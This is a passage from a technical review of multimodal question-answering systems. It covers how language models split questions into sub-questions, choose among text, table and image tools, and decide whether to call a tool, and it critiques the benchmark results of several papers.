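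| ChatGPT | 15.45 / 46.42 / 4 | 21.30 / 52.16 / 6.22 | 43.71 / 61.03 / 5.07 |

ToolsAnswer made the fewest calls and scored lowest with every model, as expected, because it can't use one tool's output to write a request to another. With ChatGPT, the new method had twice the exact-match (EM) score of mm-ReAct and made about one fewer call per question.

F1 rose by 8.9 points, much less than the 22.4-point gain in EM. Among answers that weren't exact matches, mm-ReAct's averaged about 39 F1 and the new method's about 31, so mm-ReAct more often gave an answer that partly matched the gold one. Some of the gain in EM may therefore come from shorter, tidier answers rather than better reasoning.

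The smaller models used many more calls, especially with mm-ReAct. StableLM averaged 11.52 calls out of a possible 12, so more than half of the questions must have used all 12. The new format reduced this average to 9.69 and raised EM from near zero to 18.50. Fine-tuned Falcon came close to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's results were similar on MMCoQA, the conversational version of the benchmark. It scored 58.82 F1 with 3.80 calls using the new method, and 52.17 F1 with 6.35 calls using mm-ReAct. Rajabzadeh and colleagues write that their strategy consistently beat the others, but StableLM was the one exception, scoring 16.36 F1 on MMCoQA with the new method and 17.42 with mm-ReAct.

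The study has no error analysis, so readers can't tell how many failures came from bad sub-questions, unsuitable tools or misread images. Rajabzadeh and colleagues don't report repeated runs, which would show how much the scores vary by chance, and didn't try other caps on the number of calls. They also don't give separate scores for cross-modal questions, although most questions in MultiModalQA need only one modality.

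It's also unclear whether the comparison was fair. Rajabzadeh and colleagues write in the captions of the results tables that all methods had identical tools, but in a footnote that the baseline methods used the tools from their own papers. They left this footnote out of the version for a workshop at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference, and reported the same scores. If mm-ReAct did have different tools, part of the difference in scores is due to the tools rather than to how the model split the questions.

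### Losing track of open sub-questions

A model that writes one sub-question at a time may never return to a part it hasn't answered. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, call this search drift. Their example is "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*?" Frederick Douglass published the newspaper, and the gold answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. An agent may instead settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper, and use its remaining searches to look for Nell's wife, even though the right passages are available.

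An agent can fail to retrieve a passage because no query would have found it or because the agent never sent one that would. Wei and colleagues try to separate these causes by changing how the agent chooses its searches while keeping the documents and the retriever (the program that finds passages) the same. If the changed agent finds the passage, a suitable query existed, but otherwise the reason remains unknown.

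The ExecutionRAG system keeps a register of sub-questions. It takes a question, a collection of documents and a limit of 15 search rounds, and returns either an answer or a partial answer that lists what is still unsupported.

1. The system searches once with the original question.
2. The model reads the results and writes the register. Each entry has a sub-question, its status, a short note and the passages that support it.
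3. The system picks an open entry and searches with a query built from the original question, the sub-question and the note.
4. The model updates the entries that the new passages affect. It can mark an entry as resolved, or retire it and give a reason.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no entry is open or the limit runs out.

Ordinary code outside the model prevents open entries from being removed without a reason and stores all the supporting passages. The model still decides whether the evidence for an entry is good enough.

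Wei and colleagues compared ExecutionRAG with A-RAG, an agent with the same search tools but no register. Both used GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, with two retrievers, MiniLM and Qwen3. The table shows how many wrong answers each system gave, by cause.

| Cause | MiniLM, no register | MiniLM, register | Qwen3, no register | Qwen3, register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required evidence missing | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
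| Reasoning error or premature answer | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| Abstention | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Contains the gold answer, but an AI judge marked it wrong | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

The number of wrong answers in the missing-evidence category fell by 148 with MiniLM and 109 with Qwen3, but the total fell by only 18 and 5. According to the AI judge, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.2% with MiniLM and from 42.3% to 42.8% with Qwen3. (An accuracy of 50.2% would mean 498 wrong answers, not 533. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and explain that the totals come from their separate analysis of failures.)

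The fall in missing evidence is also less certain than it looks, because the paper classified the two systems' failures differently. If ExecutionRAG marked a register entry as resolved too early, the failure counted as a reasoning error even when a required passage was missing. A-RAG has no register, so the same kind of failure counted as missing evidence. The paper doesn't separate these cases from other reasoning errors. If all 138 of ExecutionRAG's reasoning errors with MiniLM also lacked a required passage, its total for missing evidence would be 372, close to A-RAG's 382. On the same assumption, its total with Qwen3 would be 395, higher than A-RAG's 383. The real totals are probably lower, but the table alone doesn't show how much search drift the register prevented.

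The accuracy scores are better evidence that the register helps. With MiniLM, the share of replies containing the gold answer rose from 42.0% to 49.1% on MuSiQue and from 66.7% to 73.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA. On HotpotQA, where most questions have only two hops, it was almost unchanged (77.3% and 77.0%). The cost per MuSiQue question nearly doubled, from 0.34 to 0.64 cents.

Much of the benefit seems to come from just writing the register. Accuracy on MuSiQue was 44.9% for A-RAG, 48.3% when the model wrote the register once and never updated it, and 50.2% for the full system.

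### Training a model to split questions

Developers can also train a model to write better sub-questions. *Faithful in Steps*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Liu, Ru and colleagues, describes doing this for questions over text and images. One example question is about the hair color of the actress who voiced the young female mammoth in an *Ice Age* film. In a good plan, the first sub-question is who voiced the character, and the second is what color that person's hair is, with a placeholder for the first answer. A sub-question that only rewords the original question makes a bad plan.

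Their system, QDRAG, learns from how well each plan works in a search:

1. Two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each write several plans for a training question.
2. The system searches with the sub-questions of each plan and measures recall, the share of the gold texts and images that the searches find.
3. It labels the plan with the highest recall as the winner and the plan with the lowest as the loser.
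4. Training makes the smaller model more likely to write plans like the winner.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For a question x with winning plan w and losing plan l, it minimizes the average of

−log σ( β log [π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] ).

Here π(w|x) is the probability the model now gives the winning plan, and π₀(w|x) is the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds to each pair. The value falls as the ratio π(w|x)/π₀(w|x) rises relative to the same ratio for the losing plan.

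After splitting the question, QDRAG searches for each sub-question separately and keeps only the texts and images that seem most relevant to it. Liu and colleagues tested the system on 1,196 questions from MultiModalQA, using a 7-billion-parameter model for every method in this table:

| Method | Gold keywords in the reply | Score from an AI judge | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with the whole question | 42.4 | 40.6 | 38.2 |
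| The same, but keeping only the most relevant results (Sparse-RAG) | 45.9 | 46.1 | 48.1 |
| Self-Ask | 42.9 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| QDRAG before training | 46.7 | 45.4 | 53.8 |
| QDRAG after training | 49.2 | 46.3 | 57.5 |

Liu and colleagues call their keyword score exact match, but it only measures whether the words of the gold answer appear in the reply. This is more lenient than the usual exact match (EM), so their scores aren't comparable with those of Rajabzadeh and colleagues.

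Trained QDRAG scores 3.3 points higher on keywords than Sparse-RAG, which doesn't split the question, but only 0.2 higher with the judge. Its citation score, which measures whether the cited sources support the reply, is 9.4 points higher. Splitting therefore seems to help the system find and cite the right evidence more than it helps the final answer. A version that uses less compute, splitting the question in a single model call, similarly raised the citation score from 48.8 to 52.6 but left the answers about as good as before.

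The choice of retriever mattered much more than splitting the question. When Liu and colleagues replaced their small retriever with a 7-billion-parameter one, the keyword score for searching with the whole question rose from 42.4 to 67.7.

Training has also helped on text-only questions. *Dep-Search* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to track which sub-questions depend on others and to store earlier findings for reuse. It scores 44.4 on HotpotQA and 45.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA, about 12 points higher on each than Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). The two systems differ in several ways, so the gain can't be attributed to splitting questions alone.

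### Do stronger models still benefit?

The available comparisons suggest that better models gain less from a separate splitting step. *SEARCH-R* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to split questions, which another model then answers. Compared with splits from a model without this training, its splits raised F1 by a relative 23.9% when a Llama model answered, but by only 4.7% when the more capable GPT-4o-mini did.

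QDRAG's results are consistent with this. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the judge scored the full system 5.7 points higher than a search with the whole question. With a different, 14-billion-parameter model, the gain was 2.7 points. Liu and colleagues also report that the larger version of QDRAG beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on most measures, but they ran Gemini without splitting the questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether splitting would have helped Gemini.

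These models are all much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. A strong model can write its own follow-up searches in an ordinary tool loop, so prompting it to split the question may add little. A register could still help on long chains, where even a strong model may lose track of an open sub-question. To test this, researchers would need to run a current model with and without the register, using the same tools and budget. The ExecutionRAG experiment doesn't settle this, because it used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and spent almost twice as much per MuSiQue question with the register on.

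## Choosing which tool to ask

Once a model has a sub-question, it has to decide whether to call a tool and, if so, which one. Researchers call this routing.

### Three ways to pick a tool

One design uses a trained classifier, a small model that picks a source for each question from a fixed list. It takes little compute to run, but the developer first has to collect questions labeled with the right source. It typically errs by picking the wrong source for a question that looks different from those in its training data.

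In another design, the language model names the tool in its output, as in the tool loop described earlier. This needs no training, and a developer can add a tool by writing a description of it. It also needs no extra model call if the model names the tool in the same request as the sub-question. But the descriptions take up space in the context, and the model has to guess each source's contents from them. A typical error is to search text for something that is only in a table.

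A system can also query every source and merge the results, as ToolsAnswer does (Rajabzadeh et al., 2023). This avoids choosing the wrong source, but it requires more calls, and irrelevant results can cause errors in the model's final answer.

*UniversalRAG* (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared all three designs on ten benchmarks. The system could use paragraphs, whole documents, tables, images, short video clips or full videos, or answer without searching. The table also shows how often the routers chose correctly on six other benchmarks that the classifier was not trained on.

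| How the system chose | Right source, familiar benchmarks | Right source, new benchmarks | Average answer score, familiar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (2 billion parameters) | 95.8% | 71.3% | 42.4 |
| GPT-5, following a prompt | 72.3% | 77.4% | 39.3 |
| Classifier, with a prompted model when it is unsure | 96.0% | 80.7% | 42.5 |
| Every source, merged | – | – | 34.1 |
| No source | – | – | 35.6 |

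Yeo and colleagues also tested four systems that merge all the sources into one searchable index. These systems scored between 32.9 and 33.9, which is worse than using no source at all, because a written query tends to match written material even when the answer is in a picture or a video.

The classifier's 95.8% may overstate how well it chooses sources. Yeo and colleagues had no human labels for the right source, so they gave every question in a benchmark the same label. A classifier can therefore do well by recognizing each benchmark's style, which would explain the drop to 71.3% on new benchmarks. GPT-5 may also have lost credit for choosing a different source that contained the answer.

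GPT-5 did make real mistakes, though. On HybridQA, whose questions need both tables and text, its choices led to an exact-match (EM) score of 4.95, about the same as searching only paragraphs (5.10), while the classifier's choices led to 11.05. This suggests that GPT-5 often searched text when it needed a table.

Some questions need two sources. One asks how many statues of people are on the Michigan Soldiers and Sailors Monument. The text mentions four male and four female figures, so a system that read only text answered eight. A system that saw only pictures answered six, because some statues were partly hidden. A system that used both gave the correct answer, nine.

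Better routing doesn't always lead to much better answers. In *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026), trained routers picked the best of several retrieval methods 43% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. But the share of correct answers from DeepSeek-V3 rose only from 39% to between 42% and 43%. Several methods probably work equally well for many questions. Similarly, *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) compared supplying documents as text with supplying them as images, and the choice affected whether the answer was correct for only about 19% to 25% of questions.

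### What MultiModalQA's classifier shows

Talmor and colleagues built a classifier for MultiModalQA that chose among 16 question types and was right for 91.5% of the test questions. They concluded that the main difficulty in their dataset was reasoning over the context, rather than identifying the question type.

Their own results support this. ImplicitDecomp got 50.7% of the test questions wrong by exact match, but the classifier chose the wrong type for only 8.5%. So the system had the right type and still gave a wrong answer for at least 42% of all questions.

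However, the 91.5% is weak evidence of how well the classifier would route questions from real users. It was trained on almost 24,000 questions, each labelled with its correct template, and the test questions were made from the same 16 templates. Many of these questions contain obvious clues such as "on the poster", while real users may not know whether the answer is in a picture or a paragraph.

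In *ManyModalQA*, Hannan, Jain and Bansal (2020) tested how much a question's wording matters when choosing a source. They asked paid workers to write questions that would fool a robot about whether the answer was in text, a table or an image. They trained a classifier to choose the source from the question alone. It was right 77.5% of the time on these questions, compared with 92.7% for the same kind of classifier on questions pooled from three existing datasets. A stronger language model raised the figures to 81.4% and 95.4%.

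One of the misrouted questions was "What color stone is the exterior of the church made from?" The classifier chose the image, which was a reasonable guess, but the answer was in the text. A router can't reliably get such a question right without looking at the sources, because the right choice depends on what each one contains. The workers were also trying to make their questions ambiguous, so these aren't typical of what real users ask, and ordinary questions may be easier to route.

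The conclusion that reasoning is harder than routing is better supported. In ManyModalQA, the full system answered 39.7% of questions correctly with the classifier and 46.3% with perfect routing, while people scored 91.6%. Perfect routing would close only 6.6 points of the 52-point gap between the system and people. (Querying every tool and choosing an answer that two of them returned, or a random answer if no two matched, scored 21.1%.) But these tools date from 2020 or earlier. As tools get better at reading their sources, routing errors will probably cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

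### Whether to call a tool at all

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate the need for a tool from the benefit of using it. They run a model on each question x with and without the tool, and score both answers from 0 to 1. If N(x) is the score without the tool and T(x) is the score with it, then:

- The model needs the tool if N(x) is below a chosen standard of acceptable quality.
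- The benefit of the tool is T(x) − N(x), which is negative if the tool makes the answer worse.

The benefit can't exceed 1 − N(x), so searching can't help a model that already answers perfectly. It may not help a model that answers poorly either, because the search may return nothing useful.

Wu and colleagues tested seven models on three web search tasks and three calculator tasks. In the Entity task, a model writes a paragraph about a name taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI judge measures the share of its claims that are true. Wu and colleagues sorted these scores into low, middle and high categories. When they made GPT-OSS-120B search for all 500 names, 154 answers moved up at least one category, 290 stayed the same and 56 moved down. Of the 150 answers already in the high category, 48 got worse.

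One of the names was "Sky Blue". Without searching, the model described the color and scored 1. When it searched, the results were mostly about Coventry City, an English football club known as the Sky Blues. The model then wrote about football and scored 0.58 because some of its claims were false.

Searching can also make a much stronger model less accurate. On 314 short factual questions, such as which country produces a tea called Da Hong Pao, GPT-5.5 got 65% right without searching and 57% when it had to search. When searching was optional, it searched for 49% of the questions and got 66% right.

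Choosing perfectly between searching and not searching would have given 76%. But this figure comes from taking the better of two attempts after seeing both scores, so part of the gain is luck. The search tool returned at most five titles with short extracts and links. Many search agents read whole pages and search again if necessary, so a better tool might do less harm.

### Predicting need from inside the model

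Models are poor judges of when they need help, and their answers change with the wording of the question they are asked about it. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict need from the model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally while processing text:

1. The model answers each training question without the tool, and a scorer checks whether the answer is good enough.
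2. A program records the model's hidden state at the end of the question, taken from its last layer.
3. The classifier learns to predict from these numbers whether the model needs the tool.
4. The system ranks new questions by predicted need and allows calls for those at the top, up to a cap.

They also trained classifiers to predict benefit, but these were less reliable. Need depends only on the model and the question, while benefit also depends on what the tool returns.

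The caps limited calls to 20%, 40% or 80% of the questions, so they apply across questions, unlike a tool-call budget. The table gives the six open models' average scores on the search tasks, multiplied by 100. Each cell lists the score for the model's own choices first, then the score for the classifier.

| Task | 20% cap | 40% cap | 80% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a named entity (Entity) | 67.8 / 69.2 | 70.7 / 73.7 | 74.2 / 77.2 |
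| Questions from real users (InVivoQuery) | 56.8 / 57.3 | 58.3 / 58.0 | 59.2 / 57.7 |
| Short factual questions (BFCL) | 37.8 / 39.5 | 45.5 / 48.2 | 62.3 / 62.8 |

The classifier helped somewhat with entities and short factual questions, but not with questions from real users. On the short factual questions with an 80% cap, however, Mistral's score fell from 69 to 51 because the classifier allowed searches for only 47% of the questions.

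The comparison also favors the classifier, which ranks all the questions before using any calls. When a model made its own choices, Wu and colleagues counted its calls in the order the questions came and ignored any beyond the cap, so the model could not save calls for later questions that needed them more. Some models also used fewer calls than the cap allowed. With an 80% cap on the Entity task, GPT-OSS-120B scored 72 by searching for 30% of the names, while the classifier scored 76 by searching for 72% of them.

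### Training a model to skip a tool

Developers can also train the model itself to make this decision. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with AutoTool, a system based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images. AutoTool begins each response with a marker that turns on or off a tool for zooming in on part of a picture.

AutoTool learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct answer, for the right format and for good use of the tool:

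reward = accuracy + format + λ × tool reward

With the tool on, the tool reward is 1 if the model zooms correctly and gives the right answer, and −0.5 if it zooms and gives a wrong one. With the tool off, the reward is 1 for a correct answer without zooming. In all other cases it is 0.

Without intervention, the model soon stops trying the tool because it can earn rewards more easily without it. Ma and colleagues therefore adjust the weight λ according to F, the share of attempts with the tool on. The weight is 1.2 + 0.5 − F for attempts with the tool on and 1.2 − 0.5 + F for those with it off. If only 30% of attempts have the tool on, these weights are 1.4 and 1.0, so using the tool well earns more. They drop this adjustment for the last 20 of the 80 training steps, which lets the model favor either option.

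On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture, the original model scored 87.2 without tools. DeepEyes, a similar model trained to zoom in every time, scored 86.0, and AutoTool scored 88.9. The three models were trained differently, so zooming may not be the only reason DeepEyes did worse than the original. AutoTool also took 36% to 45% less time than DeepEyes, depending on the set of questions.

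Zooming is more useful on V\*, a test of small details in large pictures. The original model scored 69.1, DeepEyes 87.4 and AutoTool 90.1. But a version trained without any tool scored 85.3, so most of AutoTool's gain came from training rather than zooming.

### Using images only when they are likely to help

Li and Gai (2026), in *Modality Relevance is not Modality Utility*, apply the idea of expected benefit to MultiModalQA. Their router decides whether to use images after the system has tried to answer without them:

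1. A language model writes a draft answer from the text and the table.
2. The model then checks the question, the draft and the evidence, and judges whether an image is missing.
3. The router estimates the probability that the draft is correct and the probability that an answer using images would be correct. It bases this on the model's judgment and on simple facts such as the length of the draft and the number of images available.
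4. If images raise the estimated probability by at least a threshold τ, the system adds descriptions of the relevant images and answers again.

The system uses images if p(correct with images) − p(correct without images) ≥ τ, so it uses them less often when τ is higher. To train the router, Li and Gai recorded whether the system answered each training question correctly with images and without them.

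The system answered 35.1% of questions correctly with only text and tables, and 44.6% when it always used images. With the router, it used images for 45% of questions and answered 44.2% correctly, which is about 99% of the accuracy it reached by always using them. The comparison is approximate because the score with the router comes from half of the questions, while the other two scores come from all of them.

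Deciding after the draft helped only a little. A router that had to decide before the draft scored 43.1% with the same share of images.

Few questions benefit from images. The gold evidence includes an image for 38.5% of the questions, but adding images turned a wrong answer into a right one for only 11.8%. A system that used images only for the questions they helped would score 46.9%, 2.3 points higher than one that always used them. Images must therefore have turned a right answer into a wrong one for about 2.3% of questions.

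In this experiment, however, the router made the system slower. A question took 4.49 seconds, compared with 1.40 seconds when the system always used images. The router raised the average number of calls to the large language model from one to 2.45 per question, and there were no vision calls to avoid because a separate vision model had already written the image descriptions. The method would make more sense for a system that has to examine new images for each question, or one that uses a smaller model to check the draft.

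### Wrong tool, wrong input or needless call

A wrong choice of tool can be hard to detect from the reply. Suppose a model sends "Which Piazza film has half a woman's face on its poster?" to a text tool. None of the articles describes the poster, but the tool might return *Mask*, a 1985 film about a boy with a facial deformity, because its article mentions faces and Piazza was in the cast. The model then compares *Mask* with *Rocky V* (1990) and answers *Mask*. The correct answer is *Tell Me That You Love Me, Junie Moon*, from 1970.

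The model may not notice the mistake because it expects a film title, and *Mask* is one that appears in Piazza's filmography with a year. No later step involves looking at a poster. If the tool had returned the Italian comedy from one of the distractor paragraphs, the model would not have found it in the table and might have tried another tool.

A text tool that always gives an answer makes this error more likely. The text module in MultiModalQA's original systems estimates the probability that each paragraph lacks the answer, then answers from the paragraph with the lowest estimate, even if that estimate is high. A tool that could return "not found" would give the model a reason to try the images.

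A model can also choose the right tool but give it the wrong input, as with the sub-question about the Dallas Cowboys' stadium that left out the 2012 season. Ma and colleagues describe another case, in which DeepEyes had to work out where a person was in relation to a car but zoomed in on the car alone.

The calculator tests by Wu and colleagues give some idea of how often models fail even with a suitable tool. A calculator gives the right result for any valid expression, so a wrong final answer means the model wrote the wrong expression or misused the result. When the models had to use a calculator to square numbers of up to 40 digits, GPT-5.5 and four of the open models scored between 95% and 100%. Mistral scored 66% and the small Llama model scored 0%. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of these failures came from a wrong expression.

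Needless calls are common too. In a version of the Entity task with a different search engine, GPT-OSS-120B chose to search for 144 of the 500 names, and 65 of these searches (45%) didn't improve the answer. It also failed to search for 94 of the 173 names where searching would have helped. Telling the model to search less would probably reduce needless searches but increase missed ones.

In Li and Gai's experiment, adding an image changed the answer from wrong to right for only 21% of the questions that the checking step marked as needing one. Some needless calls only waste time and money. For example, GPT-5.5 used the calculator for 66% of a set of multiplication problems, although it could solve 99% of them without it.

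## Reading text, tables and images, and combining what they say

A model can pick the right tool and still get a wrong reply if the tool misreads its source. Text, table and image tools fail in different ways, and the model must then combine replies that may be incompatible.

### Text: copying a phrase or reading passages

Some text tools can only copy an answer from the text they read. The text module that Talmor and colleagues built for MultiModalQA does this by predicting which word starts the answer and which word ends it. A person can easily check the answer because it appears word for word in a paragraph. But the module can't count or rephrase, and because it reads the ten paragraphs one at a time, it can't combine facts from different paragraphs.

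A language model can instead read several retrieved passages together and write an answer in its own words. This solves the problem of combining facts, but the model may ignore the passages and answer from memory. Anvekar, Rajput and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Information Synthesis in Multimodal Question Answering*, tested models on ManyModalQA with and without the sources. GPT-4o mini got 81.2% of the questions right with the sources and 66.5% without them. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did slightly better without them (61.5%) than with them (58.9%). A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the passages.

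Irrelevant passages can also mislead a model. When Anvekar and colleagues added unrelated text to the sources in MultiModalQA, the same Qwen model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.4%, even though it had detailed captions for the images and tables.

### Tables: selecting cells, running commands or looking at a picture

The table module in MultiModalQA's original systems first turns the table into text, so the first row of Ben Piazza's filmography becomes "year is 1957; title is a dangerous age; role is David". It then estimates the probability that each cell belongs to the answer and selects the cells with a probability above 0.5.

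If the correct count is four rows and the module gives one of them a probability of 0.4, it answers three. The reply doesn't show that a row is missing. The module also has no operation for subtraction or division.

A language model can also write commands, such as a database query, which a program runs on the table. The arithmetic is then exact, but the model can still choose the wrong column or search for a name that is spelled differently in the table.

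A model that accepts images can also read a table from a picture. *TABQAWORLD* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures with several text formats, using Qwen3-VL-8B on three benchmarks. One of these, MMQA, dates from 2025 and is different from MultiModalQA. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers.

| How the model saw the table | WikiTableQuestions | MMQA | MMTU |
|---|---|---|---|
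| Text in JSON format | 72.2 | 59.4 | 30.3 |
| Text in Markdown format | 71.2 | 58.4 | 36.4 |
| Image | 81.8 | 61.4 | 37.4 |
| Image, with the column headers as text | 78.8 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

Each score has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the advantage of images is clear only on WikiTableQuestions. Kwok and colleagues attribute this advantage to layout. To answer "How many plants are in Algeria?", the model has to count the Algeria entries in the country column, but a text format puts the cells of a column far apart.

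Their system, TABQAWORLD, lets the model change its view as it works:

1. The model chooses an operation, such as filtering the rows, and predicts a short summary of the result (the number of rows, the columns and one key value).
2. It chooses whether to see the result as text, as an image or as both.
3. A program carries out the operation.
4. The system compares the real summary with the prediction. If they differ, the model revises its plan.

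In one example, the model planned to filter a table for Algeria and sort it by year. It predicted a key value of 1964, but the program returned 1968, so the model planned again. When predictions are reliable, the system saves time by merging several operations into one step.

The model predicts only a summary because whole tables are too difficult to predict. When Kwok and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 to predict how a table would look after sorting, it put the names in the right order but changed every number to 1.

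TABQAWORLD, which lets a model switch between viewing a table as an image and as text, raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on six benchmarks from about 74% to 85.7%. Switching views explains only part of this gain, since it improved accuracy by an average of 5.4% over the best fixed view. Planning with summaries cut the average time per question from 41.6 to 27.3 seconds. The model usually used the image, but often switched to text when it had to calculate a new column from existing ones. In either view, it still had trouble with ratios and differences, where the order of the numbers matters.

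### Where models go wrong when they query tables

A final score doesn't show which step of a table question failed. Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2025), in *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, therefore compared the calls a model made with the calls each question required. They gave models 22 tools and asked them questions about World Bank statistics, such as which country in Western Europe had the highest secondary school enrolment in 2017. The question takes five steps:

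1. Search the list of statistics for one about secondary school enrolment.
2. Look up its code.
3. Look up the codes of the countries in Western Europe.
4. Retrieve the 2017 value for each country.
5. Find the largest value.

Ferguson and colleagues refer to the required calls as "essential actions". In the table below, precision is roughly the share of a model's calls that were essential, and recall is the share of essential calls that it made. The results come from 400 questions with complete data, and the table shows five of the eight models.

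| Model | Correct answers | Precision | Recall | Attempts with a failed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 84% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 77% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 53% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 60% | 0.76 | 0.66 | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 34% |

Llama did badly mainly because it invented codes for the statistics, which led to many wrong retrieval calls. Other models often guessed the name of a statistic and searched the list only after getting an error message. Models also did arithmetic themselves, although they were instructed to use the arithmetic tools. This was risky, because accuracy fell when Ferguson and colleagues removed those tools, by 10 points for Qwen 3 32B. But no model invented data values.

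Five of the eight models recovered well from failed calls, and their accuracy changed little when a tool had returned an error. Showing the models examples of correct calls often reduced the number of failures but didn't improve their answers. A model can still request the wrong thing in a call that runs without an error. With three examples per tool, the share of Llama's attempts with a failed call fell from 34% to 20%, but its accuracy also fell, from 39% to 28%.

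### Tables inside long documents

The World Bank data was already in neat files, but many tables are in PDF documents, often several pages away from the text that refers to them. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents*, built a system for nuclear reactor safety reports. When a section mentions a table, the system finds the right page and extracts the rows and columns as structured text. It also gives GPT-4.1 an image of the page to look at before answering.

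On 50 questions that needed only tables, the system answered 43 correctly (86.0%), while RAPTOR, which searches a tree of text summaries, answered 34 correctly (68.0%). Three AI models judged each answer by majority vote.

The table extraction may not be the main reason, because the two systems differed in several other ways:

- Jeon and colleagues' system could search up to four times, choosing each step from the evidence it had collected. RAPTOR searched once.
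- It read whole sections, while RAPTOR built its summaries from pieces of about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
- It saw images of the pages, and RAPTOR saw only text.
- It used about 86,000 tokens per question, compared with 2,000 for RAPTOR.

A cheaper version, which didn't label the relations between sections, also scored 86.0% on the table questions. It still cost about 15 times as much per question as RAPTOR.

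In a separate test, removing the visual step reduced the score from ten out of ten to eight. Both missed questions needed numbers from tables, so the page images probably helped. Jeon and colleagues don't report results for a version with the same search but no table extraction, which would show how much the extraction contributed. On text-only questions, RAPTOR did slightly better (80.0% against 76.2%).

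### Images: recognizing what they show and describing it

An image tool may have to do two different jobs, recognizing who or what is in a picture and answering a question about something visible in it. MultiModalQA's original image module does only the second, because it receives the name of the pictured person or thing along with each image. For the question about the Buffalo Sabres, the input already identifies which photograph shows John Gilmour, so the module only has to detect that he isn't wearing a helmet.

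The module works from features that an object detector extracts from the picture, and it can only give answers from a fixed list. Newer vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can write any answer. Some systems have such a model describe each picture, then work only from the description. This fails if the description leaves out the detail the question is about.

### One agent for each modality

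MAMMQA, the system that Anvekar and colleagues built, makes separate model calls for reading the sources and for combining them. Each call has its own instructions, and they refer to a model with a particular set of instructions as an agent. The system needs no extra training:

1. For each modality, an agent receives the question and only that kind of source. It lists the relevant facts and notes anything that is missing.
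2. Three more agents each write a full answer. Each one receives the facts extracted from one modality and the original sources for the other two.
3. A final agent, the aggregator, reads the three answers and the reasoning behind them. It never sees the original sources.

If at least two answers agree and have clear reasoning, the aggregator chooses that answer. If two agents lack enough information and the third gives a well-supported answer, the aggregator chooses the third agent's answer. If all three disagree, it chooses the answer with the strongest reasoning. A question with all three modalities takes seven calls, and one with two modalities takes five.

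For the Piazza question, one second-step agent would start from a list of facts about the posters and read the table and paragraphs directly. Another would start from facts about the table and look at the posters directly. If the list of poster facts left out the half face, the agent looking at the posters could still find it.

Anvekar and colleagues tested MAMMQA on MultiModalQA with several models. The table shows the percentage of exact matches with GPT-4o mini, grouped by the modalities each question needed.

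| Sources needed | Step-by-step prompting | The same, with captions | MAMMQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 84.55 | 84.14 | 89.16 |
| Text | 77.67 | 77.33 | 85.57 |
| Table and text | 66.67 | 69.05 | 81.58 |
| Table and image | 53.81 | 64.98 | 70.30 |
| Image | 33.15 | 53.91 | 61.31 |
| Text and image | 55.95 | 61.90 | 59.75 |
| All questions | 64.60 | 70.39 | 76.37 |

(The text of the published paper credits the 76.37% to a Qwen model, but its results table and the preprint, by Rajput, Anvekar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Information Synthesis in Multimodal Question Answering*, give it to GPT-4o mini.)

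On image questions, captions alone raised the score by 20.8 points, and MAMMQA added another 7.4. The captions came from a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so part of the improvement may reflect better image recognition rather than a better method. MAMMQA's largest gain over captions, 12.5 points, was on questions that combine a table with text.

On questions that combine text with images, MAMMQA scored lower than using captions. The difference probably means little, because the reported percentages are consistent with a group of only 84 questions, which would make the gap about two answers.

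How well the design works also depends on the model. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, MAMMQA scored 67.56%, compared with 61.54% for captions. With the 3-billion-parameter version, it scored 52.12%, slightly below the 53.98% for captions.

Some of the supporting experiments are hard to interpret. Anvekar and colleagues replaced the separate experts with a single one and reported lower scores in all six comparisons. But the drop is exactly 4.20 points in four of them, 14.20 in another and 24.20 in the last, which is a very unlikely pattern for separate measurements.

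In another experiment, scrambling the text cut accuracy with the larger Qwen model from 67.56% to 5.92%. The paper presents this as a strength, because the system declines to answer when its evidence makes no sense. But about a third of MultiModalQA's questions need only a table or only images, so if only the paragraphs were scrambled, the system should still have answered many of those.

### Whether images are still the weak point

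With GPT-4o mini, MAMMQA scored 28 points lower on image questions than on table questions. The other three models also did much worse on images than on tables or text. MultiModalQA's image questions are mostly about visible details, but newer benchmarks also test whether a model can recognize what an image shows.

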